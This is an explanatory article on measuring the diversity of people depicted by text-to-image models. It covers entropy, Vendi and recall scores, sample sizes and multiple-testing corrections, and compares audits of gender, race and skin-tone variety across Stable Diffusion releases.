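In the old release, 1 = 0.88 + 0.12, so knowing whether the prompt was "doctor" or "nurse" helps only a little in guessing the gender. In the new one, 1 = 0.29 + 0.71, and the prompt almost determines the gender. The information term, the second number in each sum, measures how strongly the model ties gender to occupation.

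Pooled entropy can rise, suggesting greater diversity, even as the pictures for each prompt become more alike. If a model drew 10% women for both doctors and nurses, its pooled and within-prompt entropy would both be 0.47. If its successor drew 2% women for doctors and 98% for nurses, pooled entropy would rise to 1, but within-prompt entropy would fall to 0.14.

Readers therefore need to know which kind of entropy a published figure is. OpenAI's appears to be the within-prompt average, because OpenAI lists 0.17 for DALL·E 3, while the model's 86% men would give a pooled value of 0.58.

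### Scores that compare pictures directly

Category scores miss differences that have no category. If a release gave every female doctor the same face, the share of women would not change. Similarity scores don't need labels. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, as in the clustering by Luccioni and colleagues. A formula such as cosine similarity then compares the lists. Identical pictures have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones are near 0.

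The simplest such score is the average pairwise distance, the mean of (1 − similarity) over all pairs. It is 0 when all pictures are identical and approaches 1 when all are unrelated. But it becomes less sensitive as variety grows. A large set with two equally common, unrelated kinds of picture scores 0.5, one with four kinds scores 0.75, and one with eight scores 0.875.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a score that doubles when the number of equally common, unrelated kinds doubles. The calculation starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of the *n* pictures. Dividing each entry by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, written λ, are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

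Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ log λ),

which is the exponential of their entropy.

The eigenvalues work like the shares of different kinds of picture. If similarity were 1 for two people of the same gender and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues would be the shares of men and women. The Vendi Score would then be an "effective number" of genders, with a maximum of 2, and for doctors it would fall from 1.84 in the old release to 1.22 in the new one. With a finer similarity measure, the score ranges from 1, when all pictures are identical, to *n*, when no two have anything in common.

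The Vendi Score also responds when two traits always go together. Suppose one release draws young women, old women, young men and old men equally often, and the next draws only young women and old men, also equally often. Let two people have a similarity of 1 if they match on both age and gender, 0.5 if they match on one, and 0 if they match on neither. The average pairwise distance is 0.5 for both releases, but the Vendi Score falls from 2.83 to 2. Friedman and Dieng make the same point with coloured shapes. Like the average distance, separate scores for age and gender would be the same for both releases, because each trait is split evenly in both.

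The Vendi Score has the same weakness as pooled entropy if auditors mix pictures from different prompts. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, therefore extend the entropy rule to embeddings. They build a second table with the similarities between the prompts, and multiply the two tables entry by entry. Then

Conditional Vendi = exp(entropy of the combined table − entropy of the prompt table).

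The ordinary Vendi Score equals this conditional score multiplied by a term that measures the information prompts and pictures share. In one demonstration, DALL·E 3 produced various dog and bird breeds from similar prompts, then the same dog and bird in many scenes from varied prompts. The second set had a higher ordinary score, but the first had a higher conditional score.

The conditional version works even with a single picture per prompt, but estimating it accurately can take a very large sample. With a common kind of embedding, the error bound depends on about 262,000 dimensions, so Jalali and colleagues also offer an approximation that uses only the largest eigenvalues. Auditors who already have 50 or 100 pictures per prompt have a simpler option, which is to calculate the ordinary score for each prompt and average the results.

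*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings that depend on a named aspect, such as lighting or pose, and rescales the Vendi Score to run from 0 to 1. The paper compares its own method for making sets of pictures more varied with CADS, an older method that adds noise to the encoded prompt. On pictures from Qwen-Image, CADS scored higher with a general embedding (0.540 against 0.452) but lower on the aspect that users had asked to vary (0.293 against 0.379). A new release could likewise produce more varied pictures overall while depicting a narrower range of people.

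### Scores that need real photographs

Recall and coverage compare generated pictures with real ones, and both run from 0 to 1. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines recall in terms of neighbourhoods. The program draws a ball around each generated picture's embedding, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest generated neighbour. Then

recall = real pictures inside at least one ball / all real pictures.

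Coverage puts the balls around the real pictures instead, and is the share of those balls that contain at least one generated picture.

Unrealistic pictures can raise a model's recall score. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), which introduced coverage, explains that an unrealistic outlier is far from its neighbours and so gets a huge ball, which may take in many real pictures. Coverage avoids this problem but has another, which *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) describes. Where real pictures are densely packed, a few generated pictures can fall inside many balls, and adding more there may not raise the score. A release that drew 5% women could therefore score almost as well as one that drew 50%.

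A newer release may also score better just because its images are more realistic. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) found that both scores correlated fairly strongly with human evaluations of realism, which a pure diversity score shouldn't do. The scores also need a large set of real photographs, customarily with 50,000 samples, and someone has to decide whose doctors and nurses to include. They are probably the least useful scores discussed here for comparing who appears in two releases.

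### Do the scores match what people see?

The most thorough check is Google DeepMind's *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), which used 24,591 judgements of pictures from five generators. Raters saw two sets of eight pictures and chose the more diverse set, or called them equal. Each of the 86 tasks named an object and an attribute, such as an apple and its colour.

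In a pilot with known answers, raters judged sets of eight more accurately when they were told which attribute to consider. They were right 26.7% of the time without that instruction, 53.3% when the question named the attribute, and 77.9% when they also had to count the different values they saw.

The researchers then tested the Vendi Score with several embeddings, leaving out pairs that people had called equal. It picked the same set as the raters as more diverse about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the quarter of pairs where raters had counted a difference of more than four values, it agreed with them about 80% of the time. It was close to useless for recognising sets of equal diversity, as every embedding scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

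Those figures are for single pairs, but random mistakes partly cancel out over many prompts. When Albuquerque and colleagues ranked whole models, no embedding they examined in detail reversed a ranking that the human judgements had established. So a Vendi Score averaged over many prompts is better evidence than one for a single prompt.

The result may not carry over to people, because the instructions for generating the prompts excluded any category involving people. Differences between faces are also subtler than differences between kinds of fruit, and the embeddings did worst when the differences were small.

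Backgrounds are a likely source of error because most embeddings describe the whole picture, including the room, the clothes, the lighting and the camera angle. The embeddings of twenty near-identical men in twenty different hospitals can be further apart than those of twenty different people in front of a grey wall. Giving the embedding model a question about the relevant attribute doesn't necessarily help. In the DeepMind study, embeddings made with such a question did not consistently perform better than embeddings made with "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", which suggests that the text had little effect.

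Image defects can also inflate the scores. Albuquerque and colleagues point out that pure random noise scores as highly diverse, since no two noisy pictures are alike. Distorted hands and melted faces also differ from one another. If a new release removed these faults but drew the same mix of people, its similarity score could fall. This is a serious problem for comparing releases, because newer ones usually have fewer defects.

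The choice of embedding can also change the result. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* calculated the Vendi Score for 50,000 pictures made with guidance and 50,000 made without it by the same generator. Guidance usually reduces variety, but only three of the encoders gave the unguided pictures the higher score. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) tested the score on sets of coloured numerals containing one to ten different digits. The score correlated only weakly with the number of digits (0.22 and 0.37 with two embeddings). That paper was making the case for a rival measure, which reached 0.998, and its results for numerals may not apply to portraits.

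Cropping each picture to the face and using a face-recognition embedding would remove much of the background. A small test in *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) suggests that this works. In it, 25 people looked at 22 pairs of group pictures and chose the one in each pair with less similar faces. Their answers had a correlation of 0.91 with average face similarity. But each pair compared an ordinary model with one built to avoid repeated faces, so the differences may have been easy to see. The test was also about whether the faces belonged to distinct individuals, who could still all be young white men.

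Having a capable general model do the counting may prove the better approach. When Albuquerque and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to count the values of a named attribute, it did better than the human raters on the sets with known answers. It hasn't been tested this way on pictures of people, so for now the safest choice is to rely on category scores with hand-checked labels, and to use face similarity to look for sameness within a category.

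### How many pictures a comparison needs

A score varies from sample to sample even when every picture is classified correctly. If a release generates men with probability *p*, the measured share of men in *n* independent pictures has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. When the share is near 50%, a sample of 100 pictures has a margin of error of ±9.8 percentage points, the figure that Gupta and Brown report for each occupation.

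When two releases are compared, each one's share has its own error. For independent samples, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the difference as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If each share is uncertain by 9.8 points, the difference is uncertain by √(9.8² + 9.8²), or about 14 points. The seven-point rise in the share of male nurses from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to version 3 Medium is well within that range.

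The simple formula fails for shares near 0% or 100%. If all 50 pictures of a pilot show men, it gives an uncertainty of zero, whereas the Wilson interval allows for a true share of women of up to 7%. XL could therefore still occasionally depict another gender in the eight occupations for which Wu and colleagues found only one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free statistics library that includes the Wilson interval.

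Auditors can work out the sample they need in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each release needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pictures. For a rise in the share of men from 70% to 80%, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290. A rise from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250. Audits with 50 or 100 pictures per occupation can catch a collapse, such as an even split turning into all men, but they will often miss a ten-point change.

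### Pictures from one prompt are not independent

Researchers often pool pictures from different prompts to get a large sample. Gupta and Brown give an uncertainty of ±1.8 points for each release's pooled male share. Their tests treat the 2,000 pictures used to calculate each share as independent, but 100 pictures of firefighters provide little information about how a generator depicts librarians.

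Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this kind of grouping. On three language-model tests, they were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as the ordinary ones. For an average over prompts, the variance is roughly

(variance between prompts + variance within a prompt / pictures per prompt) / number of prompts.

Extra pictures per prompt only shrink the second term. With a budget of 2,000 pictures, 100 occupations with 20 pictures each will usually give a better overall average than 20 occupations with 100 each. (Entropy for a single occupation needs the larger sets, though, because of the bias in small samples.)

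Comparing the two releases occupation by occupation also helps. Occupations that one release draws as mostly male tend to be mostly male in the other, so the differences between releases vary less across occupations than the male shares do. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance.

This approach separates a strong result from a weak one in Gupta and Brown. From XL to version 3 Medium, the share of men fell by 35 points for social workers but rose by at least 10 for pilots. If the changes had a standard deviation of 15 points across the 20 occupations, the average change would be uncertain by about 7 points. The average fall of 10.9 points would still exceed that uncertainty. The average rise of 3.7 points from version 2.1 to XL would exceed its uncertainty only if the changes had a standard deviation below about 8 points. That rise may well be real for these 20 occupations, but it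 is weak evidence about occupations in general.

Albuquerque and colleagues avoid the problem by reducing all the judgements for each object to a single win for one model or the other, then testing whether the split of wins differs from what coin tosses would produce. The same test would suit an audit of releases. With 20 occupations, at least 15 would have to move in the same direction for the change to be significant at the 5% level.

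### Many tests, small effects and a margin set in advance

An audit that tests 20 occupations separately at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. The two main corrections are Holm's method, which limits the chance of any false alarm, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Benjamini–Hochberg ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no greater than (rank/m) × 5%. That result and every one ranked before it count as significant.

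The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they don't report. Chandrahas compared the published scores of nine language models on a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. Gupta and Brown corrected for the ten tests in their paper, but they also discuss many of the 80 combinations of occupation and model, where some large differences will occur by chance.

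A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter, so audits also report an effect size. Gupta and Brown use Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For the same gap, V is smaller when one group is much larger than the other. In a side test on five occupations, 68.5% of the people drawn by OpenAI's GPT-image-1 were men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. Gupta and Brown call this difference small because V was 0.080. But only 100 of the pictures came from GPT-image-1, and with equal groups the same 16-point gap would give a V of about 0.19. The gap in percentage points is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on the group sizes.

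A diversity regression is a drop in a stated score that exceeds measurement error. With enough pictures, even a drop of half a point would exceed it, so an auditor should also decide beforehand how large a drop matters. Suppose the margin is 5 points in the share of women for occupations that the old release drew as mostly male. A measured drop of 10 points with an uncertainty of ±3 is a regression that matters, because the whole interval, from 7 to 13, is beyond the margin. A drop of 1 point with the same uncertainty rules out a loss of 5. A drop of 10 points with an uncertainty of ±14 is inconclusive, because the interval includes both no drop and drops well beyond the margin. Reporting it as "no significant change" would mislead readers into assuming that the release is fine.

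These intervals account only for random sampling error. Generating more images can't remove a false drop caused by the classifier, so the auditor has to correct the labels before applying the margin.

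## Who Stable Diffusion depicts when the prompt names no group

Anyone can still run the old versions of Stable Diffusion, so researchers can test several releases in the same way. Their audits mostly show that gender diversity fell from the first versions to Stable Diffusion XL and then partly recovered in version 3 Medium, but their findings on race conflict.

### Gender from version 1.4 to XL

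In the earliest comparison, Luccioni and colleagues generated pictures for 146 professions with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2. They had a captioning model describe each picture and counted the gendered words. Women accounted for 38.0% of the gendered captions for version 1.4, 33.5% for version 2 and 20.0% for DALL·E 2. Women make up an average of 47% of the US workforce in these professions. A second model, which answered a question about each person's appearance, gave similar figures (37.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%), though it used a gendered word for fewer than half of the pictures.

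The clusters of similar-looking people point the same way. In an analysis with 12 clusters, the largest one corresponds mostly to prompts for white men. It took in 47.1% of the profession pictures from version 1.4, 58.2% from version 2 and 74.0% from DALL·E 2. Entropy across the clusters, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.64 to 0.52 between the two Stable Diffusion versions, and was 0.38 for DALL·E 2. (This is pooled entropy, which can hide changes within a profession.)

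When the prompts did name a gender and an ethnicity, entropy was about 0.95 for both Stable Diffusion versions. Version 2 could therefore draw about as wide a range of people as version 1.4, but it drew a narrower range when the prompts named no group.

The loss varied by profession. Luccioni and colleagues ranked the professions by the share of their workers who are women and split them into five groups. In the middle group, where women hold 47% of the jobs, the share of pictures in the clusters associated with women fell from 32% to 23%. In the group where women hold about a quarter of the jobs, the share stayed at 15%.

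Wu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion versions from 1.5 to XL on ten occupations. The mean absolute deviation for gender, which has a maximum of 0.5, rose from 0.417 in version 1.5 to 0.456 in 2.1 and 0.490 in XL. Cooks account for about three-fifths of the rise. Men made up 55% of the cooks in version 1.5, 72% in 2.1 and 100% in XL. Between version 1.5 and XL, the share of men also rose from 84% to 100% among pilots and from 90% to 100% among chefs.

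This audit's best-known finding is that the number of occupations shown with only one gender rose from two in version 1.5 to eight in XL. Most of that increase came before XL, since version 2.1 already had seven such occupations. For firefighters and CEOs, the results from version 1.5 and XL differ by a single picture.

The ten descriptions in the same audit, such as "attractive person", followed a different pattern from the occupations. Their average deviation fell from 0.391 to 0.357 in version 2.1, then rose to 0.411 in XL. Women made up 82% of the people generated for "attractive person" in version 1.5, 63% in 2.1 and 81% in XL. For "exotic person", the figures were 73%, 49% and 98%. With only ten descriptions, a couple like these can move the average, so the dip at 2.1 is weaker evidence than the occupation results.

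Gupta and Brown found the same trend for occupations. Their stereotype score, the average distance from a 50:50 gender split in percentage points, was 28.9 in version 1.5, 31.5 in 2.1 and 32.5 in XL. For two genders, this is the same calculation as the mean absolute deviation, so the corresponding figures from Wu and colleagues are 41.7, 45.6 and 49.0. Wu and colleagues' figures are much higher, but both sets rise from 1.5 to 2.1 and again from 2.1 to XL, even though the audits share only four occupations and used different classifiers. This agreement makes the narrowing up to XL fairly credible.

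The two studies differ, though, on which jobs changed. In Wu and colleagues' pictures, XL strengthened the stereotypes. Cooks, pilots and chefs became entirely male, while flight attendants, nurses and housekeepers stayed at 98% to 100% women. In Gupta and Brown's pictures, the increase in men from version 2.1 to XL came mainly from the ten occupations that women have historically dominated, where the share of men rose from about 59% to 65.5%. In the ten historically male occupations, it was already about 96%.

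A classifier that mistook more women for men in XL would also produce this second pattern, but the pictures of nurses suggest that this didn't happen. If all the nurses were really women, as Wu and colleagues found in their own pictures, the classifier mislabelled about as many in XL (40%) as in version 2.1 (41%), although 100 pictures per release could be too few to reveal a sizeable shift. The small image size that Gupta and Brown used could also have caused XL's poor result.

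### What version 3 Medium changed

In Gupta and Brown's audit, the pooled share of men fell between Stable Diffusion XL and 3 Medium. Nearly all of the drop came from historically female occupations, where the share fell from 65.5% to 45.2%. In historically male occupations, such as engineer and firefighter, it fell only from about 96.5% to 95%.

The share of men changed most clearly among social workers and teachers. For social workers, it fell from 80% in XL to 45% in 3 Medium. For teachers, it was between 76% and 83% in the three earlier releases and fell to 45% in 3 Medium. With 100 pictures of each, 45% is too close to half to show that women are now the majority, but drops of more than 30 points are too large to be chance.

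But 3 Medium drew 98% of pilots as men, up from between 80% and 88% in the earlier releases. This is hard to reconcile with the other audit, in which XL already drew all pilots as men. Gupta and Brown take the mix of gains and losses as a sign that the correction was selective.

Version 3 Medium returned to about the same within-prompt variety as version 1.5, the 2022 release, with a stereotype score of 29.1 against 28.9. Its pooled share of men was lower, at 70.1% against 77.0%. The two measures can differ because an occupation that goes from 60% men to 40% lowers the pooled share but is no closer to an even split. A user who asks repeatedly for one occupation therefore gets, on average, about as uneven a mix of men and women from 3 Medium as from version 1.5, although women appear more often across all occupations combined.

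### Compared with the US workforce

In every release, women made up a smaller share of the pictures than of the workforce, by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points. That average adds no information beyond the pooled share, so the individual occupations are more informative.

The largest gaps were in jobs that women dominate. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but were 31% of those in XL's images, and they are 74% of teachers but were 17% of those in version 2.1's. Women hold 48% of scientist jobs but made up only 1% to 18% of the scientists pictured, depending on the release. The models do not seem to be copying the job market here, although the official category for scientists includes psychologists, while the word "scientist" may suggest a physicist, and women are only about 20% of physicists.

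For pilots, as for nurses, how 3 Medium compares with earlier releases depends on the reference used. Women are 9% of US pilots. The earlier releases drew between 12% and 20% of pilots as women, and 3 Medium drew 2%. The new release is clearly worse when measured against equal shares, but it is about as far from the workforce figure as its predecessors, falling below it where they were above.

Luccioni and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 roughly matched women's share of the workforce in the most segregated jobs but underrepresented women in mixed ones. In the fifth of professions with the fewest women, 8.5% of its pictures fell into the clusters associated with women, while women made up 7.5% of workers. In the fifth with the most women, the figures were 83.0% and 86.8%. In the middle group, they were 32.2% and 47.1%.

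### Race: two audits in opposite directions

In Gupta and Brown's pictures, the share of people labelled white rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 57.1% in 2.1, 60.7% in XL and 62.0% in 3 Medium. The share labelled Asian fell from 18.0% to 13.3% by XL, then rose to 15.2% in 3 Medium. Across all four releases, the classifier labelled only 0.7% of people as Indian.

Most of the rise in the white share came with XL. Given how unreliable race labels are, the further rise with 3 Medium is too small to show that the model got worse on race as it improved on gender. Gupta and Brown did not test any of the racial differences for significance or compare them with the workforce.

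Wu and colleagues published the largest racial group for each occupation. White people were the largest group in every release for eight of the ten occupations, and averaging their shares gives about 75% for version 1.5, 84% for 2.1 and 70% for XL. Single occupations varied more. White people made up 66% of nurses in version 1.5, 96% in 2.1 and 60% in XL, and 55%, 91% and 60% of CEOs.

One audit shows a jump in the share of white people at version 2.1 and a fall at XL, while the other shows no change at 2.1 and a rise at XL. Differences in the occupations and labels used may explain some of this. Wu and colleagues' labels are probably better, because people settled the doubtful cases. Their results also fit the skin-tone study by Wilson and colleagues, in which the prompt "a person" produced darker skin in XL than in version 1.5. The evidence slightly favours the view that XL depicted a smaller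 share of white people than its predecessors, but a single occupation audit with 50 pictures per prompt can't establish this.

Luccioni and colleagues found little change for Black people between versions 1.4 and 2. In the professions with the most Black workers, who hold 22.1% of those jobs, the clusters associated with Black people contained 16.8% of the pictures from version 1.4 and 16.1% of those from version 2. The share fell in the two groups of professions with the fewest Black workers, from 6.6% to 4.8% in one and from 8.2% to 4.9% in the other.

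### Stereotypes that moved from one group to another

An average can also stay steady while one group replaces another. Wu and colleagues saw this with negative descriptions:

| Prompt | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor person | Black, 47% | Black, 57% | Asian, 71% |
| Illegal person | Latino, 90% | Black, 63% | Asian, 67% |
| Thug | Black, 98% | Black, 80% | Black, 86% |
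| Terrorist | Middle Eastern, 82% | Middle Eastern, 67% | Middle Eastern, 67% |

None of the people Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew for "illegal person" looked Asian, but two-thirds of those drawn by XL did. The deviation score for that prompt still improved, from 0.222 to 0.147, because the largest group in XL's images made up a smaller share than the largest group in version 1.5's. The share of taxi drivers who looked Asian also rose, from 21% in version 1.5 to 68% in XL. The researchers suspect that XL's undisclosed training data contained many stereotyped pictures of Asian people.

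Across all ten descriptions, the average deviation for race fell slightly, from 0.170 to 0.157 and then 0.154. This deserves little weight because one of the values listed for version 2.1 is 0.500, which exceeds the maximum of 0.278 for six groups, and because hardly any of the negative descriptions produced white people in any release.

All of these audits measured attributes that the researchers had chosen beforehand, and none measured age. *OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that doesn't require choosing attributes in advance. It uses a language model to suggest, from captions, which biases might appear in the generated images, and a second model to check for them by answering questions about those images. A method like this could reveal that a release had started to depict everyone as young, even if nobody had thought to measure age.

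### An audit of 103 models that asked for objects

The main evidence for steady improvement comes from Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024 and reported marginal improvements in Stable Diffusion from version 1.1 to 3.5. They prompted for three pictures of each of 100 random objects and did not measure gender, race or age.

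It uses three scores. The first, *D*, describes how evenly unrequested things are spread. Software captions the pictures, counts each object that the prompt didn't mention, rescales the counts so that the commonest is 1 and the rarest is 0, and calculates the area under the resulting curve. A high *D* means that no single extra object dominates. The second score, *H*, measures the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the caption. If the prompt is "a picture of an apple" and the picture shows an apple on a tree, the tree counts against the model. The third, *M*, is the share of pictures in which a classifier fails to recognise the requested object. The combined score is

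bias = −[ln *D* + ln(1 − *H*) + ln(1 − *M*)],

where a lower number means less bias.

People affect this score only when they appear in images prompted for something else. No prompt asks for a doctor, so a release that drew every doctor as a white man could have the same score as one that drew doctors of all races and genders. The software also deletes common colour words, including "black" and "white", from the captions. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the model depicts a narrower range of people.

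The two sets of findings also conflict less than the summary suggests. These are the scores for the main releases:

| Release | Combined score | Evenness of extra objects (*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −1.17 | 6.9 |
| 1.4 | −1.64 | 11.7 |
| 1.5 | −1.50 | 9.6 |
| 2.1 | −1.69 | 11.8 |
| XL | −1.45 | 8.7 |
| 3.5 Large | −1.77 | 11.6 |
| 3.5 Medium | −1.94 | 14.0 |

Here too, XL scored worse than version 2.1 and no better than 1.5. Vice and colleagues say that scores improved with each significant upgrade, but they compare only versions 1.4, 2.1 and 3.5, leaving XL out. They also class XL as a photorealistic model, so it doesn't count towards the falling trend they report for general-purpose "foundation" models.

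Starting from version 1.1 also makes the series' improvement look larger. The audit dates that version to 19 August 2022 and version 1.4 to the following day. From version 1.4 to 3.5 Large, the score improves by only 0.13. Two copies of version 1.5 scored −1.50 and −1.44, so scores can differ by 0.06 without a new release, and the true noise may be larger.

XL's low score comes entirely from the extra objects, which were less varied than those in pictures from 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1. XL matched the requested objects better than those models did. The low score may be partly an artefact, although it looks like the narrowing seen in people. *D* also tends to fall when a model adds fewer kinds of extra object, and a user who asks for an apple would want fewer of them.

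### A trend or one bad release?

The table below collects the audits of people. The rows with 20 occupations come from Gupta and Brown, those with ten or eight from Wu and colleagues, and the one with 146 professions from Luccioni and colleagues.

| Measure | 1.4 or 1.5 | 2 or 2.1 | XL | 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 20 occupations | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Distance from 50:50, 20 occupations | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
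| Distance from 50:50, ten occupations | 41.7 | 45.6 | 49.0 | – |
| Women in gendered captions, 146 professions | 38.0% | 33.5% | – | – |
| White people, 20 occupations | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| White people, eight occupations | 75% | 84% | 70% | – |

For gender, XL looks like the worst release in the series, though the decline probably began with version 2. The evidence of a recovery comes from one audit of one later model, and only the pooled share of men in that audit ended up better than in 2022. For race, the two audits don't support any single direction. This evidence doesn't show a steady narrowing or a steady improvement across all releases and attributes.

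*FAIntbench* (2024) is one apparent exception to XL's poor record, ranking it the least biased of seven models. But the other six included Stable Cascade, PixArt-Σ and faster variants of XL itself, and doing better than those doesn't show that XL improved on earlier versions such as 1.5.

XL's result matters more than most because so many people use the model. Vice and colleagues calculated a popularity score from likes and recent downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and XL scored highest of all 103 models. Gupta and Brown describe a "deployment gap", in which the widely adopted version is more skewed than both its predecessor and its successor, version 3.

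Many people use adapted versions of Stable Diffusion instead of the official releases. Luccioni and colleagues tested 11 more systems built on Stable Diffusion and found that the variety of people they depicted depended on how developers had fine-tuned them. Sometimes variety in gender and variety in ethnicity did not change together.

### Stable Diffusion 3.5 and other open models

Less evidence is available on how versions of Stable Diffusion after 3 Medium depict people. Gupta and Brown didn't have the hardware to run version 3.5, and the audit that did run it used prompts for objects rather than people.

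*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent audit. It covers 27 generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.5, FLUX.2 from Black Forest Labs and Alibaba's Qwen-Image, but it measures how attractive the people look. The prompts never mentioned looks, so attractiveness was also left to the model's defaults. Averaged over three automated measures, faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored about 1.2 standard deviations above photographs of real people, compared with 1.4 for XL and 1.5 for 3.5 Large.

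These figures suggest that the typical face did not become more ordinary in later releases. But the measures agree only moderately with human raters, and a higher average doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range. Across all the generators, the scores of generated faces varied more than those of the photographs.

Two audits give gender results for the older FLUX.1-dev, and these results look different from Stable Diffusion's. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports that women made up 56% of the CEOs FLUX.1-dev drew, 90% of the teachers and 100% of the nurses, but none of the software engineers. All of the CEOs were white. XL Turbo, a faster variant of XL, drew only men as CEOs and only women as teachers. With ten pictures per occupation, these figures can show only extreme differences. If all ten pictures show men, the model's true share of women could still be as high as 28%.

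*BAFIS* found that FLUX.1-dev favoured women in one part of its test and was close to balanced in another. With German prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and every other model it tested except Playground v2.5 showed a weaker male skew in technical and engineering jobs than German employment figures do. In Gupta and Brown's English-language test, however, every release drew at least 96% of engineers as men, compared with 84% in the US workforce. The same release can therefore overrepresent or underrepresent men, depending on the language of the prompt and the country used for comparison.

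Alvero and colleagues also ran prompts that left out the sex or the demographic group, and their generation scripts are public. Another team could fill the gap for FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 by rerunning those prompts and labeling the people in the images by gender, race and age.

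## How alike people in the same named group look

The largest test of flattening is Wilson and colleagues' skin-tone study, which went beyond the seven racial and ethnic prompts to cover 93 stigmatised identities. These are traits that lead other people to devalue a person, and they come from a list that psychologists published in 2018. The list includes 20 diseases, 11 disabilities, 7 ethnic identities and many other traits, such as being homeless, being divorced or having facial scars.

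The researchers prompted each release for a front-facing colour photo of a person with a given identity, against a neutral background in daylight. One baseline prompt left out the identity. They generated 50 pictures per prompt, or 4,700 per release, on default settings. XL therefore ran at its normal picture size, unlike in Gupta and Brown's audit.

### From skin pixels to a single number

The method follows *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023). A neural network marks the pixels that show skin. Software then converts their red, green and blue values to CIELAB, a colour space with three coordinates: lightness *L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white; *a*, from green to red; and *b*, from blue to yellow. Colours the same distance apart in CIELAB look about equally different to people, which isn't true of red, green and blue values.

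The *a* and *b* coordinates also give a hue angle,

hue = arctan(*b* / *a*),

which for skin usually lies between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow). The software sorts the skin pixels into five clusters and averages the three lightest, giving larger clusters more weight. Leaving out the darkest clusters removes most shadows and facial hair. Each picture ends up with one skin tone.

In its simplest form, the colour difference between two tones is the straight-line distance between them:

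ΔE = √[(L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²].

If the average tone for a prompt is (60, 14, 18) and one person's is (66, 12, 15), the difference, ΔE, is √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7. Wilson and colleagues used a later version of the formula, CIEDE2000, which corrects for how people's sensitivity to colour differences varies across the colour space. For each prompt, they calculated the average tone, then the mean ΔE between the pictures and that average.

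The study's visibility threshold of 5 comes from research on matching skin for face transplants. That threshold applies to the difference between two skin tones, but the study measures each tone's distance from an average, and two people can fall on opposite sides of that average. If tones are roughly normally distributed, two randomly chosen pictures typically differ by about 1.4 times the mean distance from the average. A score of 4.56 then implies a typical difference of about 6.4, which viewers should still be able to see.

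### One large drop, in Stable Diffusion XL

The average ΔE across the 93 identities was 8.17 in version 1.5, 8.37 in 2.1 and 4.56 in XL. Variety in skin tone changed little between the two older releases, then fell by 46% in XL.

| Prompts | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "person" (1 prompt) | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |
| All stigmatised identities (93) | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
| Diseases (20) | 7.94 | 8.03 | 3.93 |
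| Disabilities (11) | 7.97 | 7.73 | 4.09 |
| Ethnic identities (7) | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 |
| Drug use (5) | 8.13 | 10.52 | 6.38 |

The study sorts the identities into 12 categories, and 11 of them narrowed from 2.1 to XL. The exception, socioeconomic status, contains a single prompt.

From 2.1 to XL, the identities lost 3.81 on average and the plain prompt lost 3.60, so most of this loss had nothing to do with stigma. Only the remaining 0.21 could be specific to stigmatised groups, and it may be chance, because the baseline is one prompt with at most 50 pictures. If the standard deviation of the distances in that set is about half their mean, the plain prompt's 4.79 is uncertain by about 0.7 either way.

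Diseases are a more plausible case of a specific loss. They were level with the plain prompt in version 1.5 but 0.86 below it in XL, a gap slightly larger than that uncertainty. Twenty differently worded plain prompts would give a much more reliable baseline.

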